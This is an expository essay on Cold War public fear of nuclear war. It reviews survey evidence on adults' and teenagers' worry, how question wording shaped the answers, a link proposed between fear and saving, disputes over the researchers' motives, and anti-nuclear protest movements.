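| | March 1962 | During or just after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about the atomic bomb or fallout | 27 | 65 |
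| Thought about money | 87 | 76 |
| Thought about their health | 67 | 52 |
| Thought about death | 37 | 29 |
| Felt nervous or tense | 51 | 54 |
| Had headaches | 47 | 41 |
| Felt depressed or very unhappy | 30 | 29 |
| Felt "on top of the world" | 46 | 31 |
| Called themselves very happy | 23 | 28 |

The crisis made people think more about the bomb and apparently less about almost everything else, even death. Pleasant feelings became less common, but unpleasant ones did not become more common overall. Of eight physical symptoms of stress, four were more frequent than in March and four less frequent. Drinking changed more clearly, with 21 percent of people who drank saying they had drunk more than usual that week and 4 percent saying they had drunk less.

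Few people changed what they did. Only 11.5 percent said they had done anything differently because of the Cuban crisis, and about 4 percent had done something for their safety or survival. One of them was a mother who bought supplies and put them in the basement after her children brought home typewritten lists of what a family of four should store. Civil defence officials had hoped parents would respond this way when they gave children instructions to take home.

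Memories of the crisis are much more dramatic. The political scientist Richard Neustadt said of Harvard students that "these kids were literally scared for their lives". Students at the University of Michigan told researchers that they felt numb and helpless, or that everything they were doing had become meaningless. Robert Longley recalled 35 years later that after Kennedy's speech his parents moved his bed into their room because, his father said, it might be their last night alive together.

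Both kinds of evidence can be right. More than half of the people in the Illinois study said the news had disturbed them, and by an indirect measure at least a third were very worried. One woman told her interviewer that war was coming and "we're going to be bombed". She and her colleagues tried not to talk about it at work but always came back to it. Even if only 4 percent of adults across the country took some precaution, that would be more than four million people, enough to account for newspaper reports of panic buying. People who were terrified are also more likely to tell the story decades later than people who had an ordinary week.

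The study may nevertheless have missed much of the fear. Interviewing began five days after Kennedy's speech, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day. The interviewers reached only 76 people in those first two days, and nearly half of the 547 in the last four, when it was clear there would be no war. Caplovitz regretted that, in the rush, the researchers had not asked people directly how worried they had been at the worst moment. The comparison with March is also imperfect, since people may feel different in late autumn for reasons unrelated to Cuba. Residents of two small Midwestern towns also had less reason to expect a bomb than people in Chicago or Washington.

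Timing probably does not explain the whole result. People NORC interviewed at the height of the crisis were only about ten percentage points more likely to be highly worried than those it interviewed at the end. They were also less happy than people interviewed later, but they had been less happy in March as well. Caplovitz points out that anyone who had only the October interviews would have wrongly attributed the difference in happiness to the crisis. Most accounts of public feeling in the Cold War rest on single surveys, which cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

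### How the question changes the answer

The Illinois study also shows how much measured worry depends on the form of the question. An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed one asks about something the interviewer has named. The table gives Smith's figures for five questions that the same people answered in the same interview.

| Question | Form | Answer | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
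| What events of the last six months affected you and your family most? | Open | National or international politics | 7 |
| What do you worry about most? | Open | Cuba | 23 |
| What has bothered you or been on your mind most in the past week? | Open | Cuba | 41 |
| Was the atomic bomb or fallout on your mind in the past week? | Closed | Sometimes or often | 65 |
| Was the world situation on your mind in the past week? | Closed | Sometimes or often | 93 |

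These interviews could support either the conclusion that the crisis preoccupied almost everyone or the conclusion that it hardly affected people's lives. Fewer than 3 percent mentioned surviving a war in answer to either open question about worry, but 65 percent agreed that they had thought about the bomb.

Open questions measure salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind. To mention nuclear war, a person has to think of it unprompted and consider it more pressing than money, illness or a son in the navy. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined the link between open questions and salience in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*. A closed question names the subject, so people don't have to think of it themselves or weigh it against other worries. It can reveal a concern that people rarely bring up, but it can also exaggerate that concern, because saying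 that one has thought about something so serious is easy and may seem the proper answer.

A low ranking on a list of national problems is weak evidence that people were indifferent to nuclear war. In January 1963 NORC showed a national sample a list of eight issues and asked which was the most important facing the country. Communism in the United States came first with 31 percent, and danger of a world war came second with 24 percent. Someone who chose communism may still have been afraid of war, or may have thought communism would cause it. In the same survey, 41 percent chose fallout shelters as the least important issue, which fits the small number of families who built one.

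### Beliefs, feelings and inaction

By the mid-1980s psychologists had enough surveys to attempt a general account. Susan Fiske, then at the University of Massachusetts, reviewed more than 50 studies of adults and college students for a symposium on the medical implications of nuclear war. She looked separately at what people believed would happen, what they felt about it and what they did.

Fiske found that people considered nuclear war fairly unlikely within the next ten years but far from impossible. Respondents to a survey in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and those in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. Neither city represents the whole country, and the gap between the two averages shows how rough such figures are.

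When asked to imagine a nuclear war, people mostly described general ruin, such as "utter destruction" or a world with nobody left. They mentioned damaged buildings and barren land more than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. Most of the descriptions came from short telephone interviews, which may have encouraged general answers.

People became much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war between the 1950s and the early 1980s. In January 1951, 42 percent of Americans told Gallup they would feel safe in their own community in an atomic war, and 50 percent said they would feel unsafe. The share who would feel unsafe was 44 percent in places with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants and 56 percent in cities of 100,000 or more. In a 1954 study, 68 percent of respondents thought the armed forces could protect the country completely or at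 least prevent heavy damage. According to Fiske, the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s.

The public responded reasonably to the growth of the Soviet arsenal and the shift from bombers to missiles. People understood the main change in the danger, even if few knew the details.

Fiske writes that beliefs about nuclear war had changed little in four decades, apart from this loss of confidence in survival. That may be true of how people pictured the war, but it is hard to reconcile with Gallup's figures for the share of people who expected one, which fell from 76 to 19 percent in eight years and then nearly tripled in two years. Her comparison of a 1954 study with surveys from the early 1980s would miss swings in between.

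People's feelings were milder than their beliefs might suggest. Asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people typically named fear, terror or sadness, but most said they rarely thought about it and did not worry much. Women reported somewhat more anxiety than men, and students more than their parents, though some groups may have been more willing to admit fear. People also expressed concern through their views on policy, with about 77 percent supporting a freeze in which both superpowers would stop adding to their nuclear weapons. Support differed little between men and women or between rich and poor.

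Few people acted on these views by writing to politicians, signing petitions, giving money or joining an organisation. Those who did were unusual mainly in thinking about the issue often and believing they could make a difference.

To show why this puzzled researchers, Fiske compares the average American facing nuclear war to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend seldom thinks about the disease, does not look for support and carries on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and others say she is in denial. Psychiatrists such as Robert Jay Lifton explained the lack of feeling about nuclear war as psychic numbing, a deadening of emotion that lets people live with a threat.

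Fiske's simpler explanation is that most people thought nothing they could do would prevent a nuclear war. If they were right, staying calm and doing nothing was not irrational. Few people do much about any political issue beyond voting. She warns that researchers who study nuclear war are unusually concerned about it and may wrongly assume that everyone else is just as frightened underneath.

The argument is more convincing about action than about worry. People who feel they have little influence have a reason not to write to Congress, but this does not explain why they felt calm, since people often worry about things they cannot control. The cancer comparison may also exaggerate the puzzle. A diagnosis concerns one person, comes from a doctor and usually leads to treatment, all of which keep it in mind. Respondents guessed the chance of nuclear war because an interviewer asked them to,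 and they may never have put a number on it before or thought about it again.

Many of the studies in the review were unpublished, and a good number used students or residents of a single city. Fiske says that apparently no one had done the most needed research, in-depth interviews with a representative sample. Later researchers have not built much on this work. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 studies published since the end of the Cold War, but most were by people who did not work together, and no major review had appeared for more than three decades.

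### Whether fear changed how much people saved

People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save for old age or for their children. They could act on that belief privately by saving less, without joining a movement or building a shelter, and surveys of political activity would not record the change.

Lyons reports that in the early 1960s Gallup asked whether fears about nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans. Eleven percent said they found it hard to plan for the future, and another 30 percent described a general dread. But the question assumed that people had such fears, and those who said they found it hard to plan had not necessarily stopped planning.

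The economist Joel Slemrod looked for the effect in national statistics. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, argues that a greater threat shortens the future that people plan for and so makes them spend more now. A 1982 working paper by Slemrod sets out the reasoning and the calculations. In its simplest form, a person divides spending between the present, C₁, and the future, C₂, so as to maximise

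U(C₁) + β(1 − p)U(C₂)

Here U is the satisfaction from spending, β is the weight the person gives to the future, and p is the chance that a nuclear war will kill everyone in between. A higher p has the same effect as caring less about the future. In Slemrod's illustration, a 10 percent chance of such a war within about thirty years lowers the saving rate by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on how willing people are to move spending from one period to another.

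To test the idea, Slemrod compared the American private saving rate in each year from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight the nearer they think the world is to catastrophe. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, he found that a move from twelve minutes to midnight, the safest setting in those years, to two minutes was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate. The average rate was 10.2 percent, so by this estimate fear could remove about a sixth of private saving.

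There are good reasons to doubt an effect this large. The study has only 32 annual observations, during which the clock changed eight times, so anything else that altered saving at about the same times could produce the same pattern. Slemrod added the age of the population, taxes and defence spending to the calculation, and the result hardly changed in three of the four versions, but he could not rule out every alternative. The estimate also depends heavily on how he measured the threat. For 1979 to 1981, when the clock moved from nine minutes to midnight to four, the clock alone implies a fall in saving of about 0.8 percentage points, while an index that also counts Soviet weapons implies a fall of 3.9.

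A more basic problem is that the clock records its editors' opinion. Slemrod used it because no survey had asked the public the same question throughout the period, and he assumed the public's fears would broadly follow expert opinion. Gallup's results suggest they often did not. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight from 1954 to 1959, while the share of Americans expecting a world war fell to 19 percent. It moved back to seven minutes in 1960 and stayed there through 1961, when the share rose to 53 percent. If saving followed the clock in those years, it cannot have been responding to the fears Gallup measured.

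In telephone surveys in April and October 1990, Russett and Slemrod asked people how likely they thought nuclear war was and how much they saved. Those who were more afraid of war were less likely to be saving at all and planned to save less, even after the researchers allowed for demographic, economic and psychological differences.

This is more direct evidence that fear and saving are connected, but it does not show which causes the other. Someone in debt may find it comforting to think that saving is pointless because a war is coming. A general gloominess could also make people both expect war and neglect their finances, and the psychological questions in a telephone survey may not fully measure this gloominess. Interviewing the same people before and after a change in the threat, as NORC did in Illinois, would separate these possibilities better. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, so those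 who still expected a nuclear war may have been unusual in other ways.

Americans' personal saving rate fell over the 1990s, after the fear of war had receded. If that fear had strongly held down saving, the rate should have risen. Rising share prices probably explain part of the fall, since people who feel richer tend to save less, so fear may still have had a small effect. But the fall makes it unlikely that the end of the Cold War raised saving by nearly as much as Slemrod's larger estimates imply.

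## What children and teenagers feared

Psychologists began to survey children about nuclear war after the Berlin crisis of 1961. They mostly dropped the subject in the mid-1960s and returned to it in the late 1970s. By 1983 their findings were part of the political argument over nuclear weapons, and critics accused the psychologists of finding fear because they were looking for it. The best surveys withstand this criticism. They show that many teenagers in several countries worried about nuclear war, but they show less clearly how much this worry mattered in their lives.

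### Asking about the future without mentioning war

Sibylle Escalona, a psychologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, and an informal group of colleagues wanted to know whether children thought about the nuclear danger without being prompted. Between the summer of 1962 and February 1963, they tried out questionnaires on children aged 10 to 17 in and around the city. They asked the children how the world might be different in about ten years and how they would like it to be different, and invited them to make three wishes. The group worded its questions to avoid suggesting war or politics.

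Escalona (1964) reported in *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* that 218 of the 311 children, or 70 percent, brought up war and peace. They also wrote about robots, flying cars and trips to the moon. One 12-year-old thought people might have reached the moon, then added, "Maybe there will be no such thing as a world." Another child answered "We be dead" when asked about the next ten years.

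Escalona's children could have written about other things, such as flying cars. As with adults, unprompted answers like these are stronger evidence of concern than a yes to a direct question, especially since a child may give the answer she thinks an adult wants.

The 70 percent figure still needs careful reading. It counts hopes for peace as well as fears of war, though Escalona thought nearly all the children had expressed more than a pious wish. The questions were about the world, which encouraged answers about public rather than private matters. Some of the children answered in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. The group also used four versions of the questionnaire, and Escalona drew no general conclusions from the results, even about New York. The Peace Calendar, a Canadian peace movement newspaper, was less careful, telling its readers that "an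 amazing 70%" had mentioned the possibility of nuclear war.

Mentions of war and peace rose with social class, from 39 percent of the answers in the poorest groups to 62 percent in the lower middle class, 77 percent in the middle of the middle class and 100 percent in the upper middle class. The 39 percent figure excludes some 12- and 13-year-olds from Harlem, who were the most pessimistic children in the study. Escalona suggested that poor children thought less about remote dangers because they had so many immediate worries, such as gangs, school grades and finding work. The poor children who did mention war were at least as pessimistic as the richer children.

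Milton Schwebel, another psychologist, surveyed young people separately in the same period. According to an opinion article in The Harvard Crimson (1984), he used a different method from Escalona but also found that children feared nuclear war and that many expected the bomb to go off.

### From classroom questionnaires to national samples

In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Two of its members, the Harvard psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack, gave questionnaires to 1,143 pupils in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore between 1978 and 1980. Beardslee (1986) describes the results in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, a research review for the same symposium as Fiske's review of research on adults.

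The first group of pupils, in the Boston area, answered in short essays. When asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, they mentioned death, cancer, pollution and the end of the world. The later groups mostly chose from set answers. Most pupils were concerned about some aspect of the nuclear threat, but very few had taken an active position on it. Most had learned about it from the media or at school, and about 40 percent had done so by the age of 12.

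This study could not show how common such fears were. Beardslee and Mack chose schools without systematic sampling, and every question dealt with nuclear matters, so the pupils knew what interested the researchers. They also asked pupils what effects the threat of nuclear war had had on them, which assumes it had some. Beardslee accepts these criticisms and calls the results preliminary.

Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high school seniors by the University of Michigan, does not have these weaknesses. Each spring the researchers drew a representative sample of about 130 public and private schools, and between 16,000 and 19,000 seniors took part. The questionnaire covered many subjects, and one question listed national problems, including the chance of nuclear war, and asked how often the student worried about each. Another asked whether students agreed that nuclear or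 biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetime. The table gives Beardslee's figures, in percent.

| | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who often worried about nuclear war | 7.2 | 31.2 |
| Boys who never worried about it | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Boys who expected annihilation | 23.1 | 35.3 |
| Girls who expected annihilation | 20.2 | 36.0 |

Girls' worry rose dramatically too. The researchers asked the same questions every year, so a leading question could have inflated every year's figures but cannot explain the increase.

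In 1976, boys who expected humanity to be wiped out in their lifetime outnumbered those who often worried about nuclear war by three to one. By 1982 the two groups were almost the same size, because the worried group had more than quadrupled while the other had grown by only about half. Much of the change therefore seems to have been in how often teenagers thought about nuclear war, rather than in how bleak they expected the future to be. Many already held a bleak view in the mid-1970s, when nuclear war had dropped out of public argument.

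Even in 1982, more than two-thirds of the boys did not worry often. Most seniors that year also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again. Diamond and Bachman (1986), who analysed the survey in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, found that young people tended to tell themselves that nuclear war was not about to happen, rather than become fatalistic.

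Other American surveys had similar results. In the spring of 1984 Gallup interviewed a national cross-section of 514 teenagers. Fifteen percent thought a nuclear war was very likely in their lifetime, and another 51 percent somewhat likely. About half said that the possibility had some influence on how they planned for the future, and 25 percent called the influence serious. None of these surveys included young children. Videotaped discussions and reports from teachers and doctors show that some children under 11 were seriously worried, but nobody knows what share. A later review of the research, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, also notes that few studies dealt with young children.

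### Nuclear war among other worries

In the 1980s several researchers asked young people about nuclear war alongside other matters, or let them name their fears themselves, because a young person who often worries about nuclear war may worry more about exams. The table gives results that Beardslee reports.

| Place | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1983 | 913 aged 11–19 | Rate 20 possible worries | Nuclear war third; 58% worried or very worried |
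| Sweden | 917 aged 13–15 | Rate a similar list | Nuclear war first; greatest worry for 42% |
| Finland | 6,851 aged 12–18 | Name your three main fears | 81% named war |
| Toronto, 1984 | Over 1,000 in grades 9–13 | Name your three greatest worries | 51% named war or peace |
| Chicago area, 1983–84 | 356 high school juniors | What problems face the world? | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |

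John Goldenring, a physician, and Ronald Doctor, a psychologist, carried out the Californian study. They listed nuclear war among ordinary worries such as a parent's death, which ranked first, and bad grades, which ranked second. When pupils had to pick their five greatest worries, nuclear war moved up to second place. As in most of the other studies, the pupils rarely discussed nuclear war at home. Half had never talked to their parents about it, and most of the rest had done so only a few times.

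The Finnish study is the most impressive of the five. Tytti Solantaus and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to a systematic sample of Finnish adolescents as part of a survey of health habits, and 81 percent replied. Nothing about the survey suggested that the researchers were mainly interested in war, and respondents named their fears before they reached the questions about it. War was by far the most common fear in every social class. But they wrote "war", which need not mean nuclear war. Finland has a long border with Russia and had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, so some may have been thinking of a conventional invasion or a grandparent's stories.

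The Toronto study directly tests the effect of prompting, because it asked the same students to name their worries and to rate worries on a list. Fifty-one percent named war or peace unprompted, and 63 percent called nuclear war a very important worry when they saw it on the list. Prompting increased the reported worry somewhat, but most of it was present without prompting. Only 8 percent felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day.

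The Chicago result is much lower than the others, even though a question about world problems should have led more students to mention nuclear war. They may have been allowed fewer answers than the students in Finland and Toronto, who could each name three worries. American teenagers may also have thought of nuclear war less readily than Finns or Canadians, even if they agreed that it worried them when asked about it.

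In 1983 Eric Chivian, an American psychiatrist, worked with Soviet physicians on the best-known comparison between the superpowers. They questioned 293 children at two Soviet summer camps and interviewed about 50. Almost 90 percent of the Soviet children found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, and it was their greatest worry. Compared with American pupils who answered a similar questionnaire, they knew more about nuclear weapons, discussed them more at home and were gloomier about surviving a war. But 75 percent of them were hopeful that people could prevent one, compared with 25 percent of the Americans.

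This last finding may reflect Soviet schooling as much as children's feelings. Nearly all of the Soviet children had taken part in official peace education, which would have taught them that their country was working for peace. A child who told visiting foreigners that war was inevitable would have been contradicting the teachers. One of the camps was for children of airport workers and the other for children chosen for their achievements or good citizenship, so neither group was typical.

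### The case against the researchers

In September 1983, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on children's fears of nuclear war. Mirga (1983), in *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*, reports that three young people testified in a packed room. Jessica Fiedler, an 11-year-old from Iowa, said that many children were scared they might not have a future. "I want a future, too," she told the members. Republican members objected that the hearing was political and that defence policy was not the committee's business.

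Mack also testified, telling the committee that the share of seniors who expected annihilation had risen by 61 percent since 1975. This was roughly right, but a listener could easily have missed that the share had gone from under a quarter to a little over a third.

The critics had good reason to suspect the researchers' motives. Michaels (2022), a historian who studied the psychiatrists' papers for *'Wars Begin in the Minds of Men'*, concludes that they hoped to use their expertise for political ends. Escalona had been open about this from the start. She wrote that professionals' first duty was social action to prevent nuclear war, and compared studying its psychological effects to comforting children in a burning house instead of putting out the fire. She also said that preliminary observations had convinced her of the harm to children. Chivian had helped to found International Physicians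 for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning organisation that published a collection with reports on the Finnish, Swedish, Canadian and Californian surveys.

Researchers with strong views can do honest work, but they may choose questions that produce the answers they expect. The psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn made this criticism most sharply. According to an article in the conservative magazine Commentary, they argued that amateurs in survey work had produced most of the studies, and that the rest combined poor methods with an obvious political purpose.

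Some critics thought activists were causing the fear they claimed to have discovered. The *Commentary* article describes *Choices*, a course for junior high schools from the National Education Association and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Pupils discussed their feelings about accounts of Hiroshima and drew circles on a map of their own city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do. The course also advised teachers to admit their own fears so that pupils would find it easier to admit theirs. The article objected that adults pass fear on to children very readily, so the course could be producing the fear it was meant to treat. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* similarly blamed the nuclear freeze campaign, which used fear of a holocaust to win support.

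Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist known for his long interviews with children, was the most prominent critic. He said he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times. In a speech at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the summer of 1984, he mocked reporters and social scientists who questioned children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and believed them when they said they were frightened. He wanted to know which children were afraid, where they lived and "who doesn't give a damn about the nuclear bomb".

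Coles found nuclear fear mostly among children of well-off parents, particularly those involved in the antinuclear movement. Poor black children in the Boston district of Roxbury told him about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. Pueblo children in New Mexico showed more scepticism about white society than interest in its weapons.

Coles also disliked how some of his colleagues treated people who were not afraid. If such people were in "denial" or suffered from psychic numbing, then their calm was a symptom, and no child could give an answer that counted against the theory. The *Crimson* article called this bullying, though its author did not object to the researchers' political aims.

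### What survives the criticism

Monitoring the Future and the Finnish survey are the best evidence of how many young people were afraid. Both used systematic samples and covered nuclear war among many other subjects, and the Finnish researchers let young people bring it up themselves. The Toronto and Californian studies are also useful, although each covered only a few schools. The Beardslee and Mack questionnaires and the Soviet study cannot show how many young people were afraid.

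The peace courses came too late to explain the rise in worry among American high-school seniors. According to *Commentary*, the freeze movement brought the subject into schools in the autumn of 1982, but the Michigan researchers had collected that year's answers in the spring, and worry had been rising steadily since 1976. Campaigners and the news media may still have contributed to the later part of the rise. Teenagers learned about nuclear weapons mostly from television, newspapers and school. That does not make their fear artificial, since nobody could learn about the danger of nuclear war from personal experience. In *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids*, the historian Onion (2014) describes these fears as the public's fears on a smaller scale.

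The large surveys are evidence against Coles's claim about social class. In the 1982 Michigan data, seniors who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. Sheffet, Zutz and colleagues (1988) surveyed 10,720 New Jersey high school students for *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* and found similar answers across economic backgrounds. Half expected a major nuclear explosion, and a fifth expected to die in one. In Toronto, the students who felt afraid every day came from somewhat poorer families than the rest, and their parents were no more likely to have been politically active. Activist parents also seem unlikely to have caused most of the worry, since so few teenagers talked to their parents about it.

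Coles may still have heard something that the surveys missed, because in an open conversation children can talk about whatever concerns them most. Escalona's results from 1962 fit this explanation well, since poor children mentioned war less often but were no more hopeful about it. A boy in Roxbury could have agreed on a questionnaire that the world would probably be destroyed, yet had more urgent things to discuss with Coles. The Finnish results count against this explanation, because war topped the list in every class without prompting, but few Finnish teenagers lived in conditions like Roxbury's.

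Interviews have their own problems. Beardslee objects that Coles did not explain how he chose the children or which of them he quoted. Around the same time, a team that included Beardslee and Mack interviewed 31 adolescents in the Boston area for one session each. All of them said that nuclear weapons affected their lives every day, and a few had decided not to have children. The two groups of psychiatrists talked to young people in and around the same city but came away with opposite impressions. Neither group had a representative sample, and both heard roughly what they expected to hear.

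### Whether the worry did harm

Escalona feared that the nuclear threat would damage children's development. She argued that children learn how to be adults by watching adults, and they could see that the adults around them had no idea how to deal with this danger. She also argued that adolescents need a future worth growing up for. Her questionnaires could not test this hypothesis. More than 20 years later, Beardslee wrote that no study had demonstrated serious psychological harm and that no large study had tried to.

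Several surveys, however, did not find that students concerned about nuclear war were worse off. In California, the most worried pupils scored better on self-esteem and adjustment than the less worried. They also talked to their parents about nuclear war more often and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In Toronto, students who were afraid thought more about their own future and were more likely to believe they could influence politics, while those who reported no fear felt the most helpless. In Chicago, students who mentioned nuclear issues coped no better or worse than others and were no more likely to take drugs or break the law.

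These results do not show that worrying is good for teenagers. Confident young people who follow the news and can talk to their parents probably know more about nuclear weapons, and so worry more, without benefiting from the worry. Similar surveys linked fear to distress. In *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987) found that the most threatened of 270 Midwestern adolescents were also the most pessimistic about their own future. Each of these studies questioned young people only once, so none could show whether fear came before or after distress.

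*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) reports a study that followed young Finns over time. Between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, the day before the American-led air attack on Iraq began, 1,518 pupils at ten high schools in Helsinki and Jyväskylä filled in a questionnaire. One question asked how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Of the 1,493 whose replies were usable, 47 percent agreed to take part in a follow-up, and 92 percent of those eligible answered a second questionnaire in 1995. The team excluded 23 people who had already used mental health services by 1991 and two who gave incomplete answers, leaving 400 women and 226 men.

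The second questionnaire included the General Health Questionnaire, a standard screening test for anxiety, depression and similar problems. The researchers counted a score of five or more as a probable disorder. They used odds ratios to compare each group with the people who had not feared nuclear war at all. An odds ratio is the odds of a probable disorder in one group (the number of people with one divided by the number without) divided by the odds in the other.

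| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Probable disorder in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

The unadjusted odds ratio for those afraid at least weekly was 2.27. It fell to 2.01 once the researchers allowed for a general tendency to be anxious and for an immature way of dealing with stress, such as blaming others or acting on impulse. Given the confidence interval, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.26, a modest difference, or above 3. For those afraid less often, the interval includes 1, so there may have been no difference.

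Because probable disorders were so common, twice the odds means less than twice the risk. If the adjusted ratio is right, about 39 percent of those who were afraid weekly would have had a probable disorder, compared with 24 percent of those who were never afraid. Even if fear caused the whole difference, weekly fear would account for only about one in nine of the probable disorders in the study.

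It is uncertain whether fear caused any of these problems. The strongest competing explanation is that some teenagers were already vulnerable and their fear of nuclear war was an early sign of this. Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for more factors than most researchers do, including depressive tendencies, self-esteem, physical symptoms, social class and stressful events, and the link with fear hardly changed. Women were twice as likely as men to have been afraid every week and also had more problems in 1995, but adjusting for sex made little difference either.

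Still, the general tendency to be anxious predicted later problems much more strongly than fear of nuclear war did, with an odds ratio of about 4.5 between the most and least anxious groups. A short questionnaire measures general anxiety imperfectly, so the link between fear of nuclear war and later problems may partly reflect anxiety that the questionnaire missed. The researchers excluded people who had been treated for mental health problems by 1991, but some of those who remained could have had untreated problems. They also did not compare fear of nuclear war with other fears. If frequent fear of a parent's death had predicted later problems equally well, the result would reflect general anxiety rather than a specific effect of fearing nuclear war.

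Poikolainen and colleagues argue that little hidden bias can remain, because adjusting for many factors changed the odds ratio very little. But this shows only that the factors they measured explain little of the link. In their conclusion, which is more cautious than their title, they say that fear may be either a cause or a warning sign.

The timing also makes the study hard to apply to the Cold War. By December 1990 the superpowers were cooperating, and a teenager who still feared nuclear war every week may have been reacting to the crisis over Iraq or may have been unusually anxious. In 1983 the same fear was much more common and the news gave more reason for it, so it would have been a weaker sign of unusual anxiety.

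*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, another analysis of the Michigan seniors, may explain why some worried teenagers seemed to be doing well and others badly. It combines survey questions into separate measures of concern about nuclear war and despair over it, and the two were almost unrelated. Concerned students were interested in government and believed they could influence it. Despairing students had low self-esteem and poor mental health, felt alienated from politics and were more likely to misbehave. A questionnaire that measures only how often students worry about nuclear war puts both kinds in the same group, so the average result depends on how many of each are in the sample.

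## How fear turned into protest

Fear of nuclear war did not reliably lead to protest. In March 1951, when 76 percent of Americans expected another world war, hardly anyone demonstrated against the bomb. Waging Nonviolence's *Mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017) suggests that people then had little hope of getting rid of the weapons and feared being called subversive. The first large protest movement grew in the late 1950s, as the share of Americans expecting a world war fell to 19 percent.

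### Who became active

Few adults acted, and Fiske's count of those who did includes people who had only written to Congress or given money to an antinuclear group. These activists thought about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day. Most people imagined general ruin, but activists described dismembered bodies, people screaming and miles of rubble. They believed that citizens working together could influence the government and prevent a war. Their friends, families or people they admired supported their activism.

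Activists opposed nuclear weapons only somewhat more strongly than other Americans did. In some studies they were more worried and angry but less hopeless. Researchers disagreed about whether activists were better educated, better off or more liberal than average, and about whether they thought war was more likely than other people did.

Fiske also describes survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and planned their own evacuation. They thought war was likely but did not report worrying about it much. The table summarises what each group typically believed.

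| | Could citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Would they survive one? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | No | No | Nothing |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote letters, gave money, protested |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored supplies |

People in both active groups had found something they thought would help. This fits the experiments on frightening messages, in which fear changed behaviour most when people believed the recommended action would help.

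However, the surveys cannot show that these beliefs came before the activism. Someone who joins a peace group hears about nuclear war at every meeting, makes friends who approve of protest and may become more confident that protest works. Activists also tended to take part in other political causes, which suggests that many believed in political action before they took up this issue.

### Refusing to take shelter

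The earliest American protests against civil defence were small. During Operation Alert in June 1955, fewer than 30 pacifists stayed outside in New York's City Hall Park instead of taking cover. They included Dorothy Day, a founder of the Catholic Worker movement. Police arrested them. Day and a few others came back in the following years and went to jail.

In 1960, two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, helped to organise a much larger protest against the drill. Several hundred people stood in the park, many of them with children, and the police arrested only about two dozen. About 2,000 people came in 1961, the drill's last year. The protests made the drill embarrassing to enforce, but missiles had also made it less realistic, and the Kennedy administration was reorganising civil defence anyway.

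Refusing to take cover was easier to believe in than most forms of protest, because a person could do it alone in fifteen minutes and the government then had to arrest them or ignore its own rules.

### The campaign against nuclear tests

Campaigners could point to nuclear tests as a danger that already existed. Fallout from tests in the atmosphere contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones. Parents could object to this without expecting a war, which helps explain why protest grew while expectations of war were falling.

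In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began campaigning against nuclear tests in 1957, largely through newspaper advertisements. On 1 November 1961, soon after both superpowers had resumed testing, women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate. The organisers said 50,000 women took part, and the protest grew into a lasting movement, Women Strike for Peace.

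Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Every Easter its supporters marched between London and Aldermaston, where Britain designed its warheads. Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, puts the largest march at 150,000 people. In 1960 the Labour Party's conference voted for CND's policy, but it reversed the decision a year later, and Britain kept its weapons.

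Most Americans did not support the end to American nuclear tests that campaigners seemed to be asking for. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a political science dissertation, compares more than 500 opinion surveys with four arms control decisions between 1945 and 1980. It finds that the public treated American testing and a joint ban as separate questions. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60 percent wanted American tests to continue, but 67 percent favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union to end testing.

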